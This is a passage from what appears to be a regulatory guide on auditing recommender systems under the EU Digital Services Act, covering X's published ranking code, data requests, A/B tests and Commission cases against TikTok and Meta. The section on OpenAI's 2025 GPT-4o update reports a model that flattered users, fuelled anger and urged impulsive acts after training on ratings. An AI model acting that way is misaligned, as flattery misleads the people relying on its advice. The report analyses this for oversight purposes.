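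It is unclear how far Article 25 applies to ranking. Its wording fits a misleading button more easily than a weighted formula, though the Commission has said that "design", "organise" and "operate" can cover designs that keep changing. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, does little to settle the question. It covered several breaches, one of which concerned what X's blue "verified" tick leads people to believe, not how a feed works. In an April 2025 complaint against Meta under the Act, the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) reads Article 25 as essentially a ban on harmful design. Elsewhere in the complaint, it argues that a function is inadequate if users must search through numerous settings to find it. These are one party's arguments and not a ruling.

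According to the University of Luxembourg commentary, the Commission's scrutiny of TikTok's design falls under the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. An authority worried about a feed as a whole may find this route easier, because it can look at effects across millions of people without having to show that a particular screen manipulated a particular user.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further in describing manipulation, though not in binding law. In the *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019), the organisation's Committee of Ministers asked member states to hold public debates on where to draw the line between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. The ministers suggested that manipulation may be influence that is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases,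 or encroaches on the "independence and authenticity" of people's decisions. Exploiting a vulnerability doesn't require a lie, so the honest advert could qualify. "Authenticity" brings in the reflection standard and is the broadest and least certain part of the list. The ministers described the effects of this kind of persuasion as underexplored and offered the list as a starting point for debate.

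The same committee took a different approach in a recommendation adopted on 8 April 2026. The Council of Europe's *Online Safety and Empowerment of Users and Content Creators* (2026) defines user empowerment as the means by which people expand their "understanding, informed choice and control" of their online experience without becoming overburdened. This mostly matches the options and information standards. The recommendation says platforms should let people opt out of types of recommendation and hide types of content, and should explain what their systems promote and demote. It adds that such controls should "devolve power but not responsibility" to users, which addresses the worry that people will be blamed for feeds they can barely influence. Where empowerment fails to reduce harm, states should consider other proportionate measures, including duties on platforms. Trying empowerment first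 is sensible for an authority worried about paternalism.

### Evidence of a breach

No single item in the table below would normally be enough to show harm to autonomy. Regret, for example, can come from ordinary weakness of will, and a narrow feed can be what someone asked for. Evidence is much stronger when it shows that the problem grows or shrinks as the company changes the design.

| Standard | What a breach would be | Evidence that would show it |
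|---|---|---|
| Options | The person could not realistically see or do anything else | Feeds that stay narrow when users search for or ask for other things; controls that few people can find or that change nothing; heavy costs of leaving |
| Manipulation | The influence worked by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in the person's decision-making | Design documents or tests that favour moments when users are tired or upset; effects that vanish when people get a pause or a plain explanation |
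| Reflection | The feed strengthened motives that the person rejects | Limits, settings and survey answers that the feed keeps working against; lasting regret that falls when the design changes |
| Information | The person lacked what they needed, in time, to act on their values | Users who misunderstand how their behaviour shapes the feed; explanations that don't match the ranking objective; different choices once people know the facts |

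## What to ask about how the system is built

Some of the evidence in that table is in the company's files. An official who asks "how does your algorithm work?" will probably get a page of general description, so it is better to follow a video through the system and ask for something specific at each stage. Each request below helps answer at least one of the four control questions: what the system's goal is, whose reasons it responds to, who can change it, and how changes affect people.

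| Stage | What to request | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sources | Every source of videos and adverts, how many items each supplies, and what can't enter | Whose reasons |
| Input signals | Every signal about the user, the video and the moment, marked as behaviour, stated wish or guess | Whose reasons |
| Prediction models | What each model predicts, what data it learned from, how often the company retrains it, and what counts as success | Goal |
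| Ranking objective | The formula as the software uses it, with current weights, including any that differ by country, age or test group | Goal; whose reasons |
| Rules on top | Filters, boosts, caps, advert placement, and lists of accounts or topics that get special treatment | Goal; whose reasons |
| Interface defaults | The settings a new account starts with, such as autoplay and notifications, and the tests behind them | Goal; effects |
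| User controls | For each button, the stage at which it acts, how strongly, for how long, and what can override it | Whose reasons |
| Change log | The date, content, reason, test result and approver of each change | Who can change it; effects |
| People | The named people who can alter each part, and those who can stop an alteration | Who can change it |

Much of this overlaps with *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a 2023 epicenter.works briefing on what the European Commission should ask the largest platforms. Katarzyna Szymielewicz and Dorota Głowacka, who wrote it and work for civil liberties groups, want a flow chart of the whole system first and then a specification of each module. That order makes sense because an investigator can't ask about a module without knowing that it exists.

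### Candidates, signals and predictions

A video that never becomes a candidate can't appear, whatever the weights are. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of the software behind X (formerly Twitter) from the finished timeline back to its sources. It reports that X gathers about 1,700 posts for each request, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A list of the invented app's sources might explain much of what it shows. If "popular in your town" supplies half the candidates and the town loves football, betting clips will keep turning up for the man who declined them.

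Adverts often come through a separate channel, and the advertiser isn't the only one choosing the audience. The briefing describes an experiment in which researchers ran job adverts on Facebook with the same timing, bidding strategy and target audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs. An authority that asked only for the advertisers' targeting choices would have missed this difference.

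It is useful to sort the input signals into what people did, what they said they wanted and what the company guessed about them. Szymielewicz and Głowacka also suggest asking whether the system can tell approval from disapproval, since someone may comment on a post because they hate it. The time of day should be a separate question. In the case of the cosmetic advert at two in the morning, an authority would want to know whether the model receives the time and the user's recent behaviour, even if "distress" is not a listed signal.

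Prediction models are harder to inspect because people don't write their rules, and the models instead learn them from records of past behaviour. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. An authority that has the code but knows nothing about the data therefore lacks the more informative of the two.

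*Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), an expert comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's owner, Elon Musk, doesn't need to tell programmers to favour the right, because a model that has learned that anger keeps people on the platform will do so anyway. This is an opinion, and the comment offers no measurements to support it. But the mechanism is plausible, so the absence of biased instructions in the code is weak evidence that the feed is neutral.

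### A button that changes nothing

The ranking objective turns the predictions into an order. Suppose the invented app uses this formula, in which all the numbers are invented too:

Score = watch fraction + 0.5 × chance of a like − w × chance of "not interested"

The watch fraction is the share of the video that the model expects this person to watch, and w is the weight on the "not interested" button. A woman opens the app and the system has two videos to rank. For a dieting video, the model predicts a watch fraction of 0.9, a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.20 chance that she presses "not interested". For a cooking video, it predicts 0.6, 0.08 and 0.02. If w is 0.5, the scores are:

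Dieting: 0.9 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85

Cooking: 0.6 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.63

The dieting video scores higher than the cooking video, even though the model predicts she is ten times as likely to reject it. The dieting video's score is 0.95 − 0.20w and the cooking video's is 0.64 − 0.02w, so the cooking video scores higher only when w is above about 1.72, more than three times its present value.

Now suppose she presses the button on the dieting video, and the model doubles its estimated chance of "not interested" to 0.40 for the next similar video. That video's score falls to 0.75, which is still higher than the cooking video's. The order would change only if the estimate rose above 0.64. The company can therefore truthfully list the button among its system's parameters, even though pressing it did not change the order of the videos.

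The same button might work well elsewhere in her feed. If a gardening video had scored 0.80, one press would have put it ahead of the second dieting video. How often a press changes the order depends on how close together the scores are, so an authority should ask for the typical range of each prediction as well as for w.

Published weights are easy to misread without the predictions they multiply. After X published its weights in August 2026, some people claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, explains the mistake. The weights multiply the predicted chance that a given viewer will report or like the post, and do not count reports and likes already made. Reports are rare, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234, about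 as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

A company can also apply a user's control outside the scoring formula. According to the description X (2026) published with its May 2026 code, a filter removes posts that contain a muted word or come from a blocked account before any scoring takes place, while "Not interested" is only one of fifteen predictions that go into the score. Two controls that look equally firm on a phone can therefore have very different effects. A filter removes a post however long the user might have watched it, but it is crude, and muting "diet" may also remove a history programme about the Diet of Worms. An app could reasonably use weights for mild dislikes and filters for refusals, and the man with the betting clips has a strong case for a filter.

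### Rules on top and settings underneath

The score alone rarely determines a post's rank. Code that Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. If the invented app doubled subscribers' scores and the cook paid to subscribe, the cooking video's score would rise from 0.63 to 1.26 and it would win easily, with the published weights unchanged. Narayanan warns that doubling a post's score doesn't double its reach, which could rise by more or less than that depending on how users respond.

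Staff apply some rules by hand, so those rules do not appear in the ranking code. According to the briefing, internal TikTok documents obtained by journalists told moderators to mark videos by people with disabilities as "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where they were uploaded. The reported aim was to protect people from bullying. A request for the ranking code alone would not have revealed this rule, so requests should cover moderators' instructions and lists of accounts as well as software.

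Interface defaults can create some of the data that the ranking relies on. Autoplay, for example, starts the next video without a decision by the user, and the seconds that follow still count as watch time. An authority should ask which defaults new adult and child accounts start with, and whether the company discounts watch time that autoplay began. Szymielewicz and Głowacka ask what part default notifications play in driving engagement and how behaviour changes when users switch them off.

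A similar question applies to the man who sets a reminder for eleven o'clock and watches until one. The reminder may only put a box on the screen, without affecting the ranking. If so, the system goes on choosing the clips most likely to keep him watching after the reminder appears. The official needs to ask the company's engineers whether the reminder changes the ranking, which they can answer quickly.

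### Who changed it

Platforms often change the weights in their ranking formulas. Twitter kept its 2023 formula in a separate file from the code because staff adjusted it so frequently, and Narayanan noticed that someone had edited the published copy soon after its release. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights X published in August 2026, and treats such changes as easy for a platform to make. A description of the feed is therefore accurate for a particular date, and an authority needs to know what changed before and after it.

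A useful log for the invented app might record that on 3 March the weight on finishing a clip rose from 0.8 to 1.0 after a trial in which people stayed longer, that the head of product approved the change, and that nobody consulted the safety team. That entry would have made it quicker to find the cause of the betting clips. It would also have made it easier to find the trial results, which are the closest thing to evidence about effects on people in the company's files.

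Published code is a poor substitute for such a log. Bekavac and Mayer found that X released its 2025 update as one block that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. Outsiders could see how the code differed from the 2023 version, but not the order of the changes or who decided on each one and why.

The list of people should come from the permissions in the software, because a job title doesn't show whether someone can edit a weight. Some companies also have emergency settings. The briefing mentions "Break the Glass" measures that Meta has used at critical moments to limit hate or disinformation, and it includes questions about when platforms used such measures and with what result. An authority would also want to know who can switch them on and who decides when they end. For models that retrain themselves, the list should include whoever set the schedule and whoever can halt it, even though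 nobody approves each new version.

Outsiders can sometimes propose changes, though X's engineers still decide what runs on X. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says these engineers will consider code the public submits.

### Five levels of disclosure

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. The example of the woman with the dieting videos shows how much this leaves out and what each deeper level of disclosure would add.

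| Level of disclosure | What it would show in her case | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language list of main parameters | The app takes "not interested" into account | Whether it makes any difference |
| Technical description | The button raises a prediction that lowers the score | By how much |
| Weights and configuration | w is 0.5 | How large the predictions are, and so whether 0.5 is enough |
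| Source code | The order of the steps, and any filters or boosts | Settings stored elsewhere, and whether the app runs this code |
| The running model | Her videos score 0.85 and 0.63 | How she and others respond over weeks of use |

For most purposes, the third level, configuration, is the most useful for the effort it takes to examine. It is short enough to read, and it records choices that people made. Narayanan thinks information about signals and how a platform defines engagement should be an essential part of transparency, and he points out that a company can release it without the code. Source code can run to hundreds of thousands of lines and still not include the value an investigator is looking for.

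### What X's code has shown

X has tested these levels in public, mostly by accident. When it released code in March 2023, the most informative part was the separately published formula. Bekavac and Mayer cite figures that give a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author responded to that reply. These weights suggest that the company wanted conversation, whether friendly or not. But Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted, though he saw nothing to suggest that the published parts weren't authentic. The release left out the trained models and the data behind them. A former Twitter executive told Fortune (2023) that releasing the code without the training data was "completely dishonest". That seems too harsh, since the weights were useful and Twitter couldn't have published its users' behaviour without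 violating their privacy.

Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components of the 2025 version, a repository of about 615,000 lines, by how far an outsider could inspect them. For some, the code contains both the logic and the numbers. For others, it contains the logic, but the numbers in use may be set elsewhere, as with a factor of 0.75 that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Some components appear only as a call to an outside service, such as the one that attaches labels produced by Grok, X's language model. The rest are little more than names. The components that decide which posts X filters out and how it ranks them fell into the last two groups.

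They also list 13 "dead ends", places where code that runs depends on a model, service, list or setting that X didn't publish. Before recording a gap, they checked that the running pipeline could reach that piece of code, a step worth copying in any inspection. The repository still held 2023 code that the 2025 system no longer used, with 36 references to missing parameters that would otherwise have looked like withheld information. A company that hands over old code along with the new may be wasting an investigator's time, deliberately or not, so authorities should ask which parts are in use.

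In January 2026 X published the code for a new system in which a model derived from Grok ranks posts, but it withheld the model's weights "for security reasons". Researchers told Engadget that they had code to run the algorithm but no model to run it with (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). In May X added a small trained model that lets people try out the pipeline, but it may not rank posts as the full model would.

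According to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the weights. It addresses some of the earlier complaints, and the 13 dead ends in the 2025 version may not apply to it. X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules.

Nobody outside the company can tell from a repository whether X's servers run the same code. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring system themselves before the August release. Their work is good evidence that the code functions, but the model they trained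 need not make the same predictions as X's, and they didn't compare its output with what real users saw. An authority can go further by taking a sample of real requests, having the company score them again in front of the authority's inspectors, and comparing the results with the exposure log, the record of what people were shown.

### The equivalents for an AI assistant

An assistant that suggests three hotels usually has no list of ranking weights that its developer could give an authority. The developer's choices are in other parts of the system, and the authority needs to know what they are called to ask about them.

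The system instructions, the text an operator gives the model ahead of the user's first message, are the closest thing to rules added on top of the model. An instruction to mention partner hotels first, for example, is a ranking rule in ordinary English, which an official can read without an engineer. The request should cover earlier versions and any variants for different countries or customers. Models don't follow instructions perfectly, so the text is evidence of what the operator wanted, and officials have to check it against the model's answers.

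Training rewards are closer to the ranking objective. During training, developers score the model's answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the scores come from users' ratings, or from whether people keep chatting, the model may learn to please users rather than advise them well. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that AI companies optimise their models for engagement, and that this harms truthfulness and users' mental health. He gave no evidence in the article, and practice may vary between companies. An authority could check by asking for the criteria that raters and automated graders used, with examples of answers that scored well and badly.

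An assistant's stored memory of the user corresponds to input signals. If a user mentions in March that they are short of money, the assistant may still be limiting the hotels it offers them in October. The authority should ask what the assistant stores, whether that includes guesses about the user, how long it keeps them, and whether deleting an entry stops it from affecting answers.

With paid placement, it matters which part of the system the payment affects. A hotel chain might pay to be in the database that the assistant searches, to come first in the results, or to have the assistant describe it warmly. A traveller who asked for any decent hotel near the station could not detect any of these from a single reply. Contracts with advertisers and booking sites will reveal more about these payments than examining the model will.

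Responsibility is also more likely to be split between firms. A travel company may write the instructions while another firm trains the model and replaces it twice a year. The list of people who can alter each part then has to cover both firms, and the travel company's log should record each change of model, including those it didn't choose.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have two legitimate reasons for not wanting to hand over all this information. They set the weights through thousands of expensive experiments, which a rival who had the weights could skip. Spammers who knew the formula would write posts to fit it.

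The first reason is stronger for some items than for others. Narayanan says that systems built to maximise engagement follow a well-known template, so a general account of one tells rivals little they don't already know. Training data, trained models and the results of failed experiments are worth much more. X published its weights in August, which suggests that at least one large company thought it could bear the loss. That was too recent to show how much X lost, and a smaller firm with one good idea might have more to lose. It seems fair to ask a company to name the item it wants to protect and say who would gain from seeing it, instead of marking the whole file confidential.

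Gaming is a serious worry for some parts of the system. Narayanan doesn't accept it as an argument against transparency in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, though he concedes that this is hard with few engineers. The case for secrecy is strongest for a spam filter's thresholds, because a spammer who knows the limit can stay just below it. But the same kind of classifier can also push down lawful posts that come close to breaking a rule, and the people affected may never learn of it. An authority therefore particularly needs to see this part of the system, even if it is kept from the public.

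These objections are much weaker when the information goes to an authority with a duty of confidentiality, because its inspectors can examine a system's weights without revealing them to spammers or competitors. Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, distinguish horizontal transparency, which serves users and the public, from vertical transparency, which serves bodies with oversight powers. They think the Digital Services Act made its most progressive changes to vertical transparency, and that the results will depend on how those bodies use their powers.

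Some risk remains because files can leak and an inspector may later take a job with a rival. Trained models can also reveal information about the users whose behaviour they were trained on. An authority can reduce these risks by inspecting the most sensitive items on the company's own machines and recording who looked at what. It rarely needs a copy of the model, because it can choose test cases, ask the company to run them, and keep only the scores.

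If only the company and the authority see this information, the public has to trust both of them. X's August release included a page where some users can check whether labels on their account or posts might limit their reach. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and posted ten times or more in the previous month. It doesn't help someone who only reads and wants to know why the same dieting videos keep coming back. An authority that has seen the formula could help explain this without revealing any thresholds, by publishing what the system aims at, which signals it uses, which buttons act as filters, and which only slightly change a score.

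## What to ask about how the system performs

Even with the ranking formula, an authority doesn't know what happens when millions of people use the system. Officials should next ask for the company's trial results, keeping in mind that companies mostly measure what matters to them.

A system performs well for the operator of a video app if people watch for longer, come back the next day and bring in more advertising money, but it performs well for a user if she finds the recipe she came for, enjoys what she watches and stops when she means to. The two often go together, since people rarely return to an app that bores them. But if a better search tool lets her find the recipe in two minutes instead of ten, she is better off even though the company's recorded watch time falls by eight minutes.

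An authority needs results on both watch time and user satisfaction for the same changes to the app. Watch time from a trial in March can't be paired with a satisfaction survey from the previous autumn, because the survey covered an older version. If the company measured only watch time during the March trial, the authority should record that, because a company that says it has no evidence of harm may not have looked for any.

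### Twelve more minutes

The extra twelve minutes a day on the invented app could mean that people enjoyed the new formula more or that they found it harder to stop. Other results from the same trial can narrow things down. Suppose the company gave each formula to 100,000 users and kept these figures, all of them invented:

| Result | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day, all users | 50 | 62 |
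| Minutes a day, heaviest tenth of users | 140 | 215 |
| Minutes a day, everyone else | 40 | 45 |
| Users who came back the next day | 70% | 73% |
| Users with a bedtime reminder who were still watching an hour after it | 20% | 31% |
| Users who called their time on the app well spent | 64% | 63% |

A product team that looked only at total minutes and return visits would launch the formula. Most users gained five minutes, which a slightly better feed could easily explain. The heaviest tenth gained 75 minutes, which accounts for 7.5 minutes of the 12-minute average gain. More people also watched well past their own bedtime reminder.

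Overall approval in the survey fell by only one point, but the same fall would occur if approval dropped ten points among the heaviest tenth of users and stayed the same among everyone else. The authority should ask for the heavy users' answers separately.

Even a bad answer from heavy users wouldn't prove compulsion, because some are retired, or ill in bed, and glad of something to watch. The company also has to sort people by how much they watched before the trial. If it sorts them by their use during the trial, the heaviest tenth under each formula will contain different kinds of people, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment.

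### A launch that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its assistant ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company misread its own results.

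The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI went with the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

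OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that evening staff changed the model's system instructions as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the old version. OpenAI later said that launching had been the wrong call.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and a larger test would only have measured that more precisely. Relying on what users say instead of what they do would not have been enough either. A thumbs-up is already a deliberate statement, but it concerns one answer and usually comes moments after the person reads it. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, although people may be very satisfied with a chatbot that has flattered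 them for a year.

This account comes from OpenAI and includes no figures from the A/B test. Its admission that it overruled its testers is easier to believe because it is against the company's interest. OpenAI now says it will treat faults such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. An authority could ask any company which results would stop a launch, and when a result last stopped one.

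### The results checklist

| What to request | What it can reveal | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Every A/B test of the ranking, default settings and user controls over a set period, including abandoned ones | Effects on users, and alternatives the company turned down | A list that contains only launches |
| The reasons for each launch decision | Which results counted, who objected and who overruled them | Reasons that staff wrote after the request arrived |
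| Results from long-running groups kept on an older version | The combined effect of many small changes | Groups that received some of the updates anyway |
| The accuracy of inferred interests | Whether the app's picture of users matches what they say about themselves | Accuracy that means only predicting the next tap |
| Results by age and by intensity of use | Harm to groups too small to move the average | Birth dates that children made up |
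| Records of how often people use each control, and what follows | Whether a control changes anything, and whether people give up on it | Low use offered as proof that users are content |
| Internal research on wellbeing | What the company knew, and when | A list that leaves out unfinished studies |

A large company may have thousands of old tests, so it makes sense to ask first for an index with one line per test, giving the date, the feature, the measures, the result and the decision. Officials can then choose which tests to read in full. Abandoned tests can be the most valuable. Suppose the invented app once tried switching off autoplay at midnight, found that teenagers' night viewing fell by a quarter and revenue by 1%, and dropped the idea. The company could hardly claim that nothing could be done about night viewing. But companies also abandon tests because of a bug or because too few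 people took part, so the authority should read the recorded reasons before drawing conclusions.

Long-running groups matter because an ordinary test compares a new version only with the one just before it. If the invented app launches twenty changes in a year and each raises watch time by 1%, people finish the year watching about 22% more, though no single test would have alarmed anyone. A group of users kept on January's version would show the whole increase in December, but not which changes caused it. If the company never kept such a group, nobody can create one for past years. OpenAI's update is a small example of the same problem, since its parts looked fine one at a time.

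"Accuracy" can mean that a model correctly predicts what people will watch, or that its labels match the interests people say they have. Suppose the model on the invented app predicts that the man who declined betting tips will watch all ten of the ones it shows him, and he watches eight. An engineer would call the model 80% accurate, but the man would say he isn't interested in betting tips, so the app's label for him would be wrong. The company may have data on both kinds of accuracy if it surveys users about the topics it has assigned to them. The authority should ask what share of people reject a label and which topics they reject most often.

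Authorities also need to be careful when interpreting data on how people use a system's controls. According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), a European Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the non-personalised feed that EU law requires. The other 99.8% may prefer the personalised feed, may never have found the setting, or may have tried the alternative and found it dull. To distinguish these explanations, an authority needs to know how many people opened the menu, how many switched, and how many switched back within a day.

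The Commission said in November 2026 that watch time on TikTok may outweigh the "not interested" button. To judge whether such a button works, an authority can ask for a record of how many similar videos each person saw in the week before pressing it and in the week after. A fall alone doesn't prove that the button works, because people tend to press it after an unusual run of similar videos, which might have ended anyway. The company can check this by comparing them with users who saw just as many of those videos and didn't press the button.

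Research on wellbeing is the most sensitive item on the list, because it can show that a company knew about a harm. In August 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit by a majority of US states. The states had accused it of deliberately designing features that hooked children and of concealing internal research on the harm. A settlement doesn't establish that the accusation was true, but it gives companies a reason to stop doing such research or to keep it out of writing. An authority that treats every unfavorable study as an admission of wrongdoing will give them more reason to do so. It could instead ask what the company did after each study, and count it against a company if it has never studied wellbeing.

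### What the Commission says TikTok left out

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, and its case against TikTok depends partly on results of this kind. On 6 February 2026 it announced its preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Act. TikTok can respond before the Commission decides. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system, and said that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing.

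The Commission said that TikTok's assessment had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, including the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Total watch time captures neither. A count of openings distinguishes an hour-long sitting after dinner from sixty one-minute checks, some of them during lessons. Night use matters because it can take time from sleep. Neither measure proves compulsion, since a message from a friend can prompt someone to open the app, and a seventeen-year-old on holiday may be awake at one in the morning by choice. An official could ask how many openings followed a notification from the app itself, and how use on school nights compares with other nights.

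Isola compared the yearly risk reports that the Act requires from platforms (*How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, 2026). She found that TikTok's 2023 report listed ten systemic risks but did not explicitly mention excessive use. In 2024, the year the Commission opened its investigation, TikTok added a category for age-appropriate content and online wellbeing, along with a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day for minors. The Commission objects that such tools don't seem to work, because they are easy to dismiss and put little in the user's way. A company can therefore report a risk and offer a tool to address it without showing that anybody uses the app less.

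The Commission said that it relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, and replies to requests for information, as well as scientific research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. It mentioned no experiment of its own. Research on addictive features in general can show that a design like TikTok's may be harmful, but evidence that TikTok's own users behave compulsively has to come mostly from the internal data. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) noted in March that the Commission had not yet published the findings themselves, so outsiders couldn't assess those data at first.

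At a press briefing on the day of the announcement, a Commission spokesperson said that TikTok was by far the most used platform after midnight among children aged 13 to 18, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spent between four and five hours a day on it. The midnight figure is hard to interpret, because a very popular app would probably come first at midnight even if each child used it moderately. The 7% figure is more useful, because it identifies a group of heavy users that an average would hide. The spokesperson also said that the app's design features caused this usage, but neither figure can show that.

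Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every means available. A denial that broad contains nothing an outsider can check. If TikTok's records of night use and app openings support it, publishing them would be a much better answer.

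### Facebook and Instagram

On 10 July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. It objected to the same four features and cited the same kinds of evidence. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it said Meta had disregarded available information about the time minors spend on the two services at night. If so, the people who assessed the risk didn't use data that already existed, so an authority should ask what each set of results was and who received it.

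The Commission also said Meta had ignored how optimising particular formats, such as reels (short videos) and stories (posts that disappear after a day), could lead to excessive use. To answer that complaint, Meta would need to report results for each format, not only total time on Instagram.

The Commission criticized Meta's time limits more firmly than TikTok's. It said that people can easily dismiss Meta's tools, including those switched on by default for teenagers, and that the tools "do not lead to a meaningful reduction" in use. Its criticism of TikTok's tools was based mainly on how they are built. Ease of dismissal is a weaker argument, since some people do stop when a reminder appears. The claim about reduced use concerns a measured result, but the Commission's announcement didn't include the measurement.

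Meta disagreed, saying the Commission had failed to reflect the significant steps it had taken to protect teenagers. According to Swissinfo's *Meta afirma que Bruselas no tuvo en cuenta sus acciones*, the company pointed to its Teen Accounts, which automatically limit what young users see and let parents block Instagram at night or restrict it to 15 minutes a day. The Commission considers that parental controls work only for parents with the technical skill and the time to learn them.

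Meta describes what parents can do, while the Commission is asking what happens in practice. Three figures would help narrow the disagreement: the share of teenagers' accounts that a parent supervises, the share where the parent has set a night block, and those teenagers' use before and after the block was set. If, hypothetically, only 2% of accounts had a night block, it could work perfectly and still make almost no difference to teenagers as a whole. Neither the Commission's announcement nor the statement that Swissinfo reported includes these figures.

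Meta's risk reports may have made the gap harder to see. Isola found that the Facebook and Instagram reports didn't treat physical and mental wellbeing as a separate risk, on the grounds that it applies to every problem area, and contained no analysis dedicated to harm from designs that keep people engaged. Wellbeing does apply to every area, but unless the reports also treat it as a separate risk, nobody has to produce a result for it.

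The Commission hasn't treated the companies as identical. According to Expansión's *La UE declara culpable a Meta por "diseño adictivo"* (2026), a senior EU official saw a "slight difference" between them, saying Meta had always tried to address the protection of minors. Some lawyers also criticize the case, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the legal basis of the finding against Meta contestable.

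By early December 2026 the Commission had made no final decision on addictive design against either company, so officials elsewhere can use its indicators now but can't cite its findings as proof that either design causes compulsive use. Both companies could still avoid a decision by offering changes the Commission accepts, but in September a Commission spokesperson said it had received "nothing satisfactory" that would let it close the case (Eunews, 2026). inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, counted 20 preliminary findings under the Act and fines for only three firms: X and the online shops AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million). Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it replies that its decisions must hold up in court.

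## What data about individual people are needed, and how to protect them

An average can hide what a small group of users sees, as well as how long the heaviest users watch. Suppose that dieting videos make up 3% of the feed for 99% of the invented app's users and 60% for the other 1% (both figures are invented). The average is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 3.6%, which would not raise concern. But 1% of 10 million users is 100,000 people, and each of them sees 60 dieting videos a day if they watch 100 videos.

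The average can improve while things get worse for this group. If a new formula cut most users' share from 3% to 1.5% and raised the heavy group's from 60% to 80%, the average would fall by more than a third, to about 2.3%, and the company could truthfully announce that it had reduced dieting content.

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025, describes an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers. The researchers asked them how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled the content the same teenagers saw over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of that content was "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that judged body types. Among the rest, it was 3.3%. The average, counting every teenager equally, is about 4.7%, which doesn't show that about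 a fifth of them saw this content at roughly three times the rate of the others.

An authority could sensibly start by asking the company how many users get more than half of their feed on a given topic. The answer would reveal such a group without exposing anyone's individual records. But it wouldn't show how people came to be in the group, whether they tried to get out, or what happened when they did. Meta's researchers could not tell whether Instagram made the teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad went looking for such posts. Answering that question requires records that follow individual people.

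### The minimum record for one person

Suppose one of the 100,000 is a woman who complains that her feed is full of dieting videos. To judge her complaint, an investigator would need at least these fields:

| Field | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Items shown | Each video and advert, with the time, its position and the source that supplied it | What did she see? |
| Items considered but not shown | The best-placed candidates that lost, with their scores | What could she have seen instead? |
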